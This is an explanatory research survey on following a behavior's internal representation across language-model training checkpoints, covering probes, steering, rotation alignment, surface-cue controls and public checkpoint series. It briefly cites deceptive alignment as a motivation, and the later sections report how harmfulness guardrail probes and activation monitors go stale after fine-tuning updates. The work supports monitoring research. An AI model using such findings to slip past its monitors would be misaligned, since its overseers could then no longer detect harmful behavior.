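# Tracking a behavior's internal representation across training checkpoints

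## What is being followed through training, and in what ways can it change?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps, one batch of text at a time. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one point during training. An early checkpoint can be run like any other model, but it performs less well. If a developer saves checkpoints regularly, researchers can examine them one by one to see how a behavior developed.

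The behaviors being tracked are mostly dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations. A sycophantic model, for example, agrees with users whether or not they are right. If a user asks a factual question and adds that they are fairly sure of the wrong answer, the model agrees with that answer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) measures such a trait with a written description and a rubric that a second language model uses to score each response from 0 to 100.

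The network turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads the vector it receives and adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Many concepts and dispositions seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. To find a direction for sycophancy, Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompt the model to write sycophantically and then in the opposite manner, and keep the responses that pass the judge. They then average the residual-stream activations at one layer for each set of responses and subtract one average from the other.

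Researchers can use a direction to read a property from a model's activations or to intervene on them. A probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction from labeled examples and reads the property by measuring how far an activation lies along that direction. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to test whether the output shifts. Ablation removes a direction or a component to find out what depended on it.

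Looking inside a model is useful in practice because developers check a model and then keep training it. Suppose a team measures sycophancy at one checkpoint, fits a probe to detect it, and works out which parts of the network produce it. Further training may change how the network produces sycophancy without changing the test score. The probe would then measure something that no longer matters to the behavior, and test questions written with the old mechanism in mind may miss situations where the new one fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap". It argues that safety measures based only on behavior are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training for reasons that will not hold afterwards. *Position*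 (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most interpretability research analyzes a single finished model, often a single checkpoint, and so cannot explain why the computation developed.

### Behavior, information, readout and circuit

"The model's sycophancy" can refer to at least four things, and much confusion comes from switching between them. The behavior is what the model outputs. The information represented is what its activations contain, such as which answer the user favors. The readout is the later computation that turns this information into an answer. The circuit is the full set of components and connections that carry out the task, from the user's words to the reply, and the readout is its final stage.

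A variable can easily be decodable, meaning that a probe can read it, without being used. A model has to track the user's opinion just to summarize the conversation, so a probe may well find that opinion in a model with no sycophancy at all. The opinion counts as used only if changing it inside the model changes the answer as predicted. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found that probes could read a variable almost perfectly at checkpoints where pushing along the same direction hardly moved the answer.

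For a circuit, the standard example is a simpler behavior than sycophancy. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". In trained models, some attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another) move candidate names toward the output, and others suppress the name that occurs twice. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed this task through the training of several Pythia models, an open series described below. Early in training, the models do worse than chance. The smallest of the three main models, with 160 million parameters (weights), picks the right name on only 31.7% of prompts at step 2,000, because heads that copy the repeated name already work while the head that will later suppress it has almost no effect. Its error on ordinary text falls steadily over the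 same period, so overall performance doesn't reveal this problem.

### Five things that can happen between two checkpoints

Take two checkpoints that are equally sycophantic on every available test. Five different histories could lie between them.

Perhaps the computation behind the sycophancy is the same and in the same place, even though training has changed the weights.

The coordinates may have drifted. Suppose every activation *h* becomes *Rh*, where *R* is a rotation, and every later layer that read the activation through a matrix *W* now uses *WRᵀ*. Since *RᵀR* is the identity, *WRᵀRh* = *Wh*, and the network's output is unchanged. A frozen probe, made at the old checkpoint and reused as is, still computes *w·Rh* and gets a different number. A refitted probe, made afresh at the new checkpoint, can find the direction *Rw* and recover the old value. Real drift is messier than a pure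 rotation. Activations also grow or shrink, which is why Moskvoretskii and colleagues set steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length in the model they steer. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem for its purposes by comparing networks only through quantities that rotation and overall rescaling do not change.

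The readout may change while the information stays the same. For example, later layers might use the user's favored answer to raise that answer's score at the first checkpoint, but to lower its rivals' scores at the second. Dahiya and Blondin report a related case, though there the behavior changed too. They replaced the activation at the second mention of the repeated name with random numbers of the same overall size. At step 2,000, this raised the 160M model's preference for the correct name by 0.92 logits (logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens). At the end of training, the same replacement lowered that preference by 4.13. This is evidence that the activation's causal role changed from hurting the preference to supporting it. But the replacement wipes out everything at that position, so it cannot show whether the information stored there stayed the same.

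The same algorithm may move to other components. For example, one head might identify the user's opinion at the first checkpoint and a different head at the second, while the algorithm's steps stay the same. Dahiya and Blondin credit Tigges and colleagues (2024) with showing that broad algorithms and functional roles can stay stable through training while the components that implement them change.

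Alternatively, the model may have learned a new algorithm for the same behavior. An early model could be sycophantic by repeating whatever answer the user mentioned, while a later one could infer from the user's profession or politics what they would like to hear. The two models would score alike if every test question contained a stated opinion, but only the later one would flatter a user who gave a biography and no opinion. A finding that the behavior stayed the same therefore applies only to the tests used.

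Coordinate drift leaves the computation alone. A new readout, new components and a new algorithm are all forms of rebuilding, in the sense of a change in the computation that produces the behavior. In the ideal case each history has its own signature:

| What changed | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Works as before | Works; finds the same direction | Old steering direction and old ablations have their old effects |
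| Coordinates only | Loses accuracy; recovers once a map lines up the two activation spaces | Works; finds a different direction | Old direction weakens, refitted direction has the old effect; the same components still matter |
| Readout | Works as before | Works; finds the same direction | Changing the information has a new effect on the answer, or acts through different later layers |
| Components, same algorithm | Works at layers after the new components have written their result; may fail before that | Works, perhaps best at another layer | Ablating the old components matters less, ablating the new ones matters more; changing the information itself has its old effect |
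| Algorithm | May work or fail | Often works, since information can outlast its use | Changing the old variable no longer moves the answer as predicted |

A refitted probe can succeed in every row, so it barely helps to tell the rows apart. A frozen probe that fails rules out very little, since drift, new components and a new algorithm are all still possible. A frozen probe can also keep working when the readout has changed, so its success doesn't show that nothing has changed. The rows differ most in the last column, where telling them apart requires interventions on the information as well as on particular components.

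Even these can mislead. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the main suppressing head in three fully trained Pythia models, the preference for the correct name weakened considerably. The models still chose correctly on 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts because other components also contribute. A test that counted only right and wrong answers would have made that head look nearly irrelevant in the largest model. Training can also make several of these changes at once, such as rotating the space while replacing heads. The table therefore lists expectations, which researchers can check properly only on networks whose mechanism they know in advance.

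### The public checkpoint series

Few developers publish their intermediate checkpoints, so researchers rely on a few open series. The most used is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), from the research group EleutherAI, which has eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on a large public collection of mostly English text called the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, every size was trained on the same text in the same order. Each run has 154 checkpoints: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so the checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, in a run of roughly 300 billion. Anyone who finds a change between two checkpoints can reconstruct exactly which text the model was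 trained on between them.

*PolyPythias*, a 2025 release by van der Wal and colleagues, adds 45 runs with new random seeds, nine at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, and about 7,000 more checkpoints. Researchers can use these to check whether a change recurs across runs or happened by chance in one. Dahiya and Blondin found the below-chance period in all nine additional 160M runs they checked from this collection.

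Pythia's training stops at pretraining, the long first phase of predicting text, so its models never learned to act as assistants. This seriously limits its use for studying dispositions such as refusing harmful requests. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models also go through post-training, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes in three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks where a program can check the answer. The smallest OLMo-2 model, with 1 billion parameters, has 267 published pretraining checkpoints, saved at least every 1,000 steps, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). A separate series covers the start of its training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used all 37 checkpoints in that series, one every 1,000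 steps from 0 to 36,000, in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*.

OLMo-3 comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides base model training into three stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion, and a final stage on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. Intermediate checkpoints have been released for each stage. Comparisons between the two sizes should use token counts, because the same step number corresponds to different amounts of training data. The checkpoint list in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) shows that the 32B model reaches about 8.4 billion tokens at step 1,000, while the 7B model reaches that count at step 2,000.

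Apertus, a multilingual Swiss model family, is useful mainly for checking whether findings from OLMo hold in a model with different data, a different tokenizer and a different training recipe. Its developers publish intermediate checkpoints, data pipelines and training code, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) trains the earlier models further. The checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used are about 210 billion tokens apart, compared with about 4 billion for OLMo-3-7B.

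### What the spacing can and cannot resolve

A series of checkpoints shows the order of two events only if a checkpoint falls between them. It misses anything that appears and disappears between two consecutive checkpoints.

The suppressing head in Pythia-160M directs less than 1% of its attention to the repeated name at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000, the next checkpoint. Almost all of the rise to its final 93% therefore happens between these two checkpoints, although at step 3,000 the head's direct push against the repeated name is still only about a fifth of its final strength. To study this interval, Dahiya and Blondin used a new training run of the same architecture with a checkpoint every 50 steps through this period, which teys7007 has made public in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*. Accuracy in that run was lowest at step 2,850. This locates the new run's low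 point to within 50 steps, but it does not correct the official run's figure of 2,000, because the two runs differ and each may have its own low point.

How closely spaced the checkpoints need to be depends on when the change happens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia models begin to prefer correct word forms ("I am" over "I are") by about 100 million tokens, a period that Pythia's early checkpoints cover well. For OLMo-3-7B, the first checkpoint the study used after initialization, step 1,000, comes at roughly 4 billion tokens, long after the same change. Persona directions develop later, and OLMo-3's checkpoints are just close enough together to track them. The direction for an "evil" persona reaches its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, or around three checkpoints in. With Apertus's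 spacing, all of these changes are over before the end of the first gap between checkpoints.

Post-training has even fewer checkpoints available. For OLMo-3-7B, the panel in *Coopshift* (2026) has one model from the end of SFT and one from the end of DPO. Comparing these two models can show that something changed between them, but not whether the change was gradual or sudden. The instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B is a partial exception, with checkpoints released every 60 steps from step 60 to step 360, plus the final model.

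Researchers also skip some of the released checkpoints, usually to save computing time. Xun used eight of Pythia's 154. In the 12B model, steering briefly worked at step 8,000, but the effect had gone by step 16,000, the next checkpoint Xun used. Pythia's release includes seven checkpoints between those two, so the study's choice of checkpoints, not the release, limited how precisely it could date the change.

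### Different labels, identical weights

Tracking a representation across checkpoints assumes that a file labeled "step 64,000" holds the weights from step 64,000. Before running any experiment, Xun computed a hash of the weights in every checkpoint, a short fingerprint that is the same whenever the weights are the same, and required all the hashes within a training run to differ. The standard version of Pythia-2.8B, a widely used model, failed this check because differently labeled checkpoints held identical weights.

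Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced the fault through five generations of repositories. The first two showed no noticeable problem. In the third, every checkpoint was a copy of an earlier generation's final model. In the current standard repository, the fault depends on the file format. The single-file versions repeat one set of weights at every step, and those weights are almost identical to the final model of the deduplicated run. In the version split across several files, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model at that step. The current deduplicated repository contains a valid series of checkpoints, although Li's retraining experiments suggest that its model was actually trained on the standard Pile. EleutherAI has begun repairing the files.

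The repeated weights are especially likely to mislead this kind of study. A frozen probe would transfer perfectly between any two of those checkpoints, and every steering direction and ablation would keep its effect, just as expected if nothing relevant had changed. Xun's check detects the repeated weights. Applied to the split files alone, it would not detect the problem, because their hashes differ from step to step. Detecting it requires comparing them with the deduplicated run.

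Differing hashes can also mislead, because files that contain the same weights can have different hashes. An unsigned web note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, reports that for one small Pythia model, the final checkpoint and the default download match in one file format but differ in another, possibly because of a later conversion. Hashing only the weights, rather than the whole file, avoids this problem. The note also records a mislabeling that no check for duplicates would reveal. Until February 2026, the repositories for the 14M and 31M Pythia models held versions trained on deduplicated text, so the published comparisons between the original run and the PolyPythias seeds at those two sizes varied both the seed and the training data.

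## What does a probe show when it is applied at every checkpoint?

Researchers track a property with a probe by repeating the same small experiment at every checkpoint. In a report posted on the research forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace did this for harmfulness across 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from the untrained network to the final instruction-tuned model.

For each of seven kinds of harm, including privacy violation and financial crime, Maruyama and Pace took 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and 1,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They set aside about 150 more of each for testing.

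The probe needs one vector per prompt, but the model produces one per token. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) use the vector at the last token, when the model has processed the whole prompt. Reblitz-Richardson averages the vectors over all tokens.

The next step is to fit a direction. The simplest method is the difference of averages described earlier, *w* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless). Logistic regression instead adjusts *w* and an offset *b* until 1/(1 + e^−(*w·h* + *b*)) is as close as possible to the labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, across the training activations *h*. Logistic regression can give less weight to directions along which activations vary for reasons unrelated to harmfulness. With either method, the score for each held-out prompt is *w·h*. The usual summary of these scores is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random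 harmless one, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

The choice of layer needs particular care in a study of training because the information may move between layers. Picking the best layer at each checkpoint lets the probe follow that movement, but the curve then mixes readings from different layers. Using a fixed layer avoids this but may miss the information at some checkpoints. Maruyama and Pace fixed layer 15 because it worked best in the final model, a choice that could favor late checkpoints.

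Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show how much a probe's accuracy can vary with the setup. In their experiment, a model reads a list that pairs names with tasks, then some distracting text, and must then give the task for one name. In Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, a probe at a fixed middle layer recovered the right task on 65% to 71% of trials by the end of training. A second implementation, which chose its layer once on separate data, reached 97.2% on the 1.4B model. The two implementations share no analysis code, so the choice of layer may not be the only reason for the difference.

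### Refitting the probe or freezing it

A probe refitted at each checkpoint tests whether a linear classifier can read the information from the model at that point in training. If the probe is instead trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to later ones, it tests whether the information still lies along the direction found at that first checkpoint.

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning that rewarded working code. The accuracy of a frozen probe fitted on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of refitted probes fell only to 0.792. The frozen probe had clearly gone out of date. But Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that these two numbers don't separate the loss due to rotation from the loss due to missing information. A new probe might, for instance, use a cue that the old one didn't. Even the decline in refitted accuracy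 is uncertain, since they found no clear trend in it across five checkpoints of another model, an OLMo-3 model trained on code.

A probe's failure supports weaker conclusions than its success. As the rotation example showed, a frozen probe can get worse even when no information has been lost. In a sycophancy experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 while a refitted probe stayed at 1. A refitted linear probe can also fail because the information has taken a nonlinear form. In the same paper's example with pictures of birds, a linear probe fell to chance at one layer, although a nonlinear probe could still read the background.

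A frozen probe may keep its AUROC but stop working at its original threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a threshold at which a probe for harmful prompts flagged 1% of harmless ones, then kept the probe and threshold through ordinary public model updates. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058 in their 18 main comparisons, but in the worst case the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can push harmless prompts over the threshold. A stable frozen AUROC therefore means that the old direction still ranks prompts about as well as before, though the activations may have shifted substantially.

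How fast a probe goes out of date also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trains probes to predict a model's benchmark performance. One design, trained at step 200,000 of OLMo-3, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the last checkpoint. Another design's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

### High scores from an untrained network

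Maruyama and Pace refitted their harmfulness direction at every checkpoint. AUROC was about 0.9 or higher almost from initialization, before the network could have learned anything about harm, though they had expected it to rise as the model learned. The measure was saturated, meaning it started so near its maximum that later improvements could barely raise it.

The researchers suspected that the probe was using surface cues. An untrained network still gives each word its own random vector. If harmful prompts often contain words that are rare in ordinary instructions, the average activations of the two groups will differ, and a linear probe can separate them by vocabulary alone.

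One test of this used a language model to reword the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. Early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. For violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so the rewording had left some cue in place. Harmful prompts from another source, paired with various harmless datasets, also gave surprisingly high scores at some early checkpoints.

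The most informative test used data from *False Sense of Security* (Wang et al., 2025), which replaced the harmful content of prompts with something benign and kept the sentence structure. On these pairs, the probe's AUROC was near chance for the untrained network (0.5 to 0.7, according to an earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace) and then rose fairly steadily with training. When the benign versions were also paraphrased, so that their sentence structure no longer matched that of the harmful prompts, early scores were high again. Sentence structure was therefore a cue, as well as vocabulary.

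In the study, the harmfulness direction turned during training. Its cosine similarity across checkpoints (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was high within a training phase and dropped between phases, most of all from the base model to supervised fine-tuning. Directions from about step 80,000 onward still had a high AUROC when applied unchanged to later checkpoints, including those from post-training, so a frozen direction can rank prompts well even after the model's own direction has turned considerably. But these tests used the original prompts, so the frozen directions may have been detecting vocabulary rather than harmfulness. Even the direction from the untrained network scored highly on later checkpoints, though it did badly on early ones.

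### Controls for surface cues

The untrained network is the easiest control to run, because most public checkpoint series include step 0. Anything a probe can decode from it comes from the input and the architecture rather than training.

As another check, Maruyama and Pace shuffled the labels of the training prompts, refitted the direction and tested it on the true labels. The AUROC averaged 0.51 over 20 repeats, so the procedure has no built-in bias. But the AUROC varied more between repeats late in training, which means that an arbitrary direction at a late checkpoint can separate the classes well by chance.

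Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe is memorizing labels. A control task gives each word a fixed random label, and a probe is trained to predict it. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) shows why selectivity is worth computing at every checkpoint. In OLMo-2-7B, selectivity for a word's dictionary form rose during training, even though probes were more accurate at early checkpoints than at the end. Accuracy alone would suggest that the model was losing the information. Early activations probably make it easy to identify almost any word, so a probe can do well on both tasks by memorizing labels.

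A word-count baseline is a classifier that uses only the words a text contains. Wu and Wei ran one on 14 public safety datasets and got AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. With only 32 labels, a probe on activations reached an AUROC of 0.90 on half of these datasets.

The same baseline undercuts an appealing story about the order in which abilities emerge. Reblitz-Richardson followed four linear probes through the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2-1B and recorded when average accuracy across layers reached 0.70:

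| Distinction | Accuracy from words alone | Step at which the probe reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word or neutral word | 0.86 | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 0.63 | 5,000 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 0.59 | 6,000 |

The order is the same in both columns. The probes may succeed earlier on tasks where the label is easier to predict from individual words, so this order may not mean that the model learns moral words first and grammar last.

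Testing a probe on a construction left out of its training data gives stronger evidence. For the third task, Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs such as lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother, in which the verb stays the same and a mild word changes the moral meaning. The pairs use four constructions, and a probe trained on three is tested on the fourth, which contains almost none of the training words. In the finished 1B model, the probe still averaged 0.848, against 0.598 for the word-count classifier. Across the early checkpoints, the probe's score on the held-out construction rose from 0.55 at initialization to about 0.82 by step 9,000 and then stayed near that level, an increase that is hard to explain by vocabulary.

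### Measuring fragility after accuracy saturates

Accuracy on the single-word moral task reached about 0.95 by step 4,000 and barely moved for the remaining 32,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson therefore proposed a second measure, fragility, which is the amount of noise needed to break a probe. The method trains a probe on clean activations at a layer and then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to the test activations. It increases *σ* through a fixed list of values. The critical noise *σ*\* is the first value at which accuracy drops below 0.6:

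*σ*\* = min { *σ* : accuracy(*h* + *ε*) < 0.6, *ε* ~ N(0, *σ*²*I*) }

A low *σ*\* means the representation is fragile. A high *σ*\* can mean that the two classes lie far apart or that many dimensions carry the same distinction.

In OLMo-2-1B, the average *σ*\* across layers rose from 0.52 at step 0 to 18.3 at step 4,000. It then fell to 4.7 by step 36,000, while accuracy stayed flat between those two steps. In OLMo-3-7B, the average rose from 2.91 at step 0 to 5.29 at step 353,000 and 6.19 at about 1.4 million steps. This model was measured at five checkpoints, and the largest noise value tested was 10.

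Correcting for activation size removes most of the late decline in the 1B model's critical noise. The same noise disrupts small activations more than large ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations at each layer and checkpoint to a common size, average critical noise stayed nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0 between steps 4,000 and 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson treats activation size as a problem for comparisons between layers and considers raw values safe to compare across checkpoints at a fixed layer. This is hard to reconcile with the corrected curve, because rescaling would have left the decline in place if each layer's activations had kept their size.

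The measure does slightly better in a fine-tuning comparison. Three copies of an early checkpoint were trained further, one on moral tales, one on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin's prose. All three ended with probe accuracies of about 0.75. After correction for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the repetitive statements, 1.75 for the tales and 1.87 for Darwin. The 95% interval for the difference between the statements and the tales barely excludes zero, running from 0.01 to 0.91.

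Reblitz-Richardson also describes three standard controls without running them: holding out every sentence that contains a given word, testing on paraphrases, and building pairs in which surface features no longer match the label. Reblitz-Richardson argues that transfer to held-out constructions makes the first and third unnecessary. This is reasonable for the context-dependent pairs, but the main fragility curve comes from the single-word pairs, where words alone already give 0.86.

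### How many labels the probe gets

Wu and Wei dealt with saturation by building harder data. Each pair in their truth dataset differs only in the answer, as in "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". With a million labels, probe error (1 − AUROC) on OLMo-3-7B fell from 0.286 at step 10,000 to 0.151 at the end of stage 1 and 0.105 at the end of stage 2. It was 0.111 in the released base model, which had also been through the long-document stage. For the 32B model, the error fell from 0.177 at step 15,000 to 0.103 at the end of stage 1 and 0.072 in the released version. Truth was still becoming easier to read long after the moral-word probe had stopped improving, although on a different task and model. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, and they chose the layer separately for each probe, so part of the improvement could come from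 a change of layer.

Few studies have anything like a million labels, and the number matters. Across finished models, Wu and Wei found that the error of a probe reading all layers roughly follows

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) · *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *D* the number of labels, *E*(*N*) the lowest error the model allows, and *B* a constant fitted to each model family and task. With no labels the error is 0.5, or chance. As labels accumulate it approaches the floor *E*(*N*), and it gets there sooner in larger models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance, while the 72-billion-parameter one needed 240. The simpler last-token probe, which they used on the checkpoints, follows a similar law with a more gradual decline.

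When a probe is trained on few labels, its error curve across checkpoints reflects both how well the activations separate true from false and how quickly a probe can learn to separate them. With 1,000 labels, probe error on OLMo-3-7B fell by a quarter to a third, from 0.21 in the base model to between 0.14 and 0.16 in the post-trained models. With a million labels, it fell by about 14%, from 0.111 to 0.096. Two teams studying the same checkpoints could therefore disagree about how much post-training changed the representation of truth only because one had more labels.

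### Reading a probe curve

Each of the five kinds of change described earlier can produce a rising, flat or falling curve, depending on the probe and where it reads:

| What changed | Rising | Flat | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Unrelated variation shrinks, so the classes overlap less | Expected, though a saturated test looks the same | Unrelated variation grows and blurs the classes |
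| Coordinates only | The layout moves toward that of the later checkpoint where a frozen probe was made | A refitted probe follows the move | A frozen probe no longer matches the layout |
| Readout | A probe in a late layer picks up the answer itself, which has become clearer | Expected at layers before the readout | A probe in a late layer loses a trace of the answer |
| Components, same algorithm | New components write the information before the probe's layer, where old ones wrote it after | Old and new components both write it before the probe's layer | New components write it only after the probe's layer |
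| Algorithm | The new algorithm computes the variable more clearly | The variable remains readable but the model no longer uses it | The new algorithm doesn't compute the variable |

The first row describes a realistic possibility. Maruyama and Pace found that the clusters of harmful and harmless prompts both became much tighter during training, and they suggest that this alone could raise AUROC. Tightening would raise it only if the clusters tightened faster than they moved toward each other.

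Plotting the frozen probe's curve alongside that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint can't distinguish new components from coordinate drift, because either can lower the frozen curve without lowering the refitted one. Probing every layer helps identify new components, since the layer where the probe works best may change when they take over.

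## When an old probe stops working, has the information gone or only moved?

When a refitted probe succeeds where a frozen one fails, the new probe may be using a different cue, because a probe trained on labels can use anything that separates the classes. In a stricter test, researchers run the same prompts through both checkpoints, fit a map from the new activation space to the old one without using labels, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations.

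If the map is linear, the old probe and the map together amount to one particular linear probe on the new activations. A refitted linear probe with enough labels should therefore do at least as well. When the frozen probe has failed, the other two scores suggest what happened:

| Old probe on mapped activations | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information has moved |
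| Fails | Works | The new probe reads a different cue, or the map is too restricted or badly fitted |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or no longer in a linear form |

### Fitting a rotation

Let *X* hold the new checkpoint's activations at one layer and *Y* the old checkpoint's, with one row per prompt and the prompts in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection *W* that brings *XW* as close as possible to *Y*:

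minimize ‖*XW* − *Y*‖² subject to *WᵀW* = *I*

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the quantity to minimize is the total squared distance between matched activations. Expanding it gives

‖*XW*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 tr(*WᵀXᵀY*)

A rotation preserves lengths, so ‖*XW*‖ = ‖*X*‖ and only the last term depends on *W*. The best *W* therefore maximizes this trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The singular value decomposition of *XᵀY* is *UΣVᵀ*, where *U* and *V* are orthogonal and *Σ* is diagonal with entries *σᵢ* ≥ 0. The trace then equals Σ *σᵢzᵢᵢ*, where *Z* = *VᵀWᵀU*. Since *Z* is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when *Z* = *I*, which gives *W* = *UVᵀ*.

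Before fitting, researchers usually subtract each checkpoint's average activation. Otherwise a large average can dominate *XᵀY*, and the rotation mostly aligns the two averages. A new activation *h* then maps to (*h* − *μ*(new))*W* + *μ*(old). Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, instead transfer the classifier to the new checkpoint, which is equivalent. For a probe with direction *w* and offset *b*, the new direction is *Ww* and the new offset is *b* + *w·μ*(old) − *Ww·μ*(new). If the offset isn't corrected, the probe's threshold will be wrong, as with Shire and Kim's guardrail probes.

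An affine map allows *W* to be any matrix and adds an offset. Unlike a rotation, which preserves every length and angle, it can stretch some directions, shrink others and mix them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters and an affine map about 16.8 million. Low-rank maps restrict the change to a chosen number of directions, *r*, so they can be used to test how complicated the change was.

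*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves that a rotation can approximately align two embedding spaces if the dot products between pairs of examples are similar in both. If those dot products differ by a root-mean-square amount *δ*, some rotation brings matched points within an average squared distance of √(2*D*)·*δ*, where *D* is the number of dimensions. The team tested this by retraining a movie recommender each month and reusing genre classifiers from the first version. Rotating the new vectors worked better than fitting an unrestricted linear map. However, the recommender was trained only on dot products, which a rotation preserves, so the result may not carry over to models trained differently.

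*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that the usual training objective for language models fixes a representation only up to an invertible linear map. For example, if training stretches the final activations and adjusts the output weights to compensate, the predictions stay the same.

### A worked example

Suppose that at the old checkpoint harmful prompts average +1 along some axis and harmless prompts average −1, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The difference between the scores of a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is *Φ*(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution.

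If training rotates the whole space by an angle *θ*, only part of the separation still lies along the old direction, and the frozen probe's AUROC becomes *Φ*(√2 cos *θ*). At 60 degrees it is about 0.76, and at 90 degrees it is 0.5. Beyond 90 degrees the probe does worse than chance because it ranks harmless prompts above harmful ones.

In the plane of the rotation, the old activations have variance 2 along the class axis (1 from the separation and 1 from noise) and variance 1 perpendicular to it. The new activations are *X* = *YR* for some rotation *R*, so *XᵀY* divided by the number of prompts is *Rᵀ* times a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. This is a singular value decomposition with *U* = *Rᵀ* and *V* = *I*. The fitted map is therefore *W* = *Rᵀ*, and *XW* = *YRRᵀ* = *Y*. Applied to *XW*, the old probe scores 0.92 again for any rotation angle.

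A rotation can't fully repair a change that also mixes directions. Let *a* be an activation's position on the class axis and *b* its position on a second axis that carries only noise. Suppose the new checkpoint stores *a* + 2*b* where the old one stored *a*, and stores *b* as before. The added noise lowers the frozen probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.74, and the best rotation raises it only to about 0.80. An affine map or a refitted logistic regression can restore it to 0.92 by subtracting 2*b*. But a direction refitted as a difference of averages would stay at 0.74, since the class averages haven't moved, and this result would wrongly suggest that information had been lost.

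### Monitors that go stale after an update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the largest test of this kind, and it studies probes that monitor a deployed model. Duan trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of routine update. Some updates were forms of quantization, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory. The others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training small additions to the weights. A developer can keep these additions separate or merge them into the model, and QLoRA trains them on top of a quantized model.

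The 2,520 completed combinations covered four probes, six layers and five training subsamples per probe. Duan counted an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as large.

| Update | Cells | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

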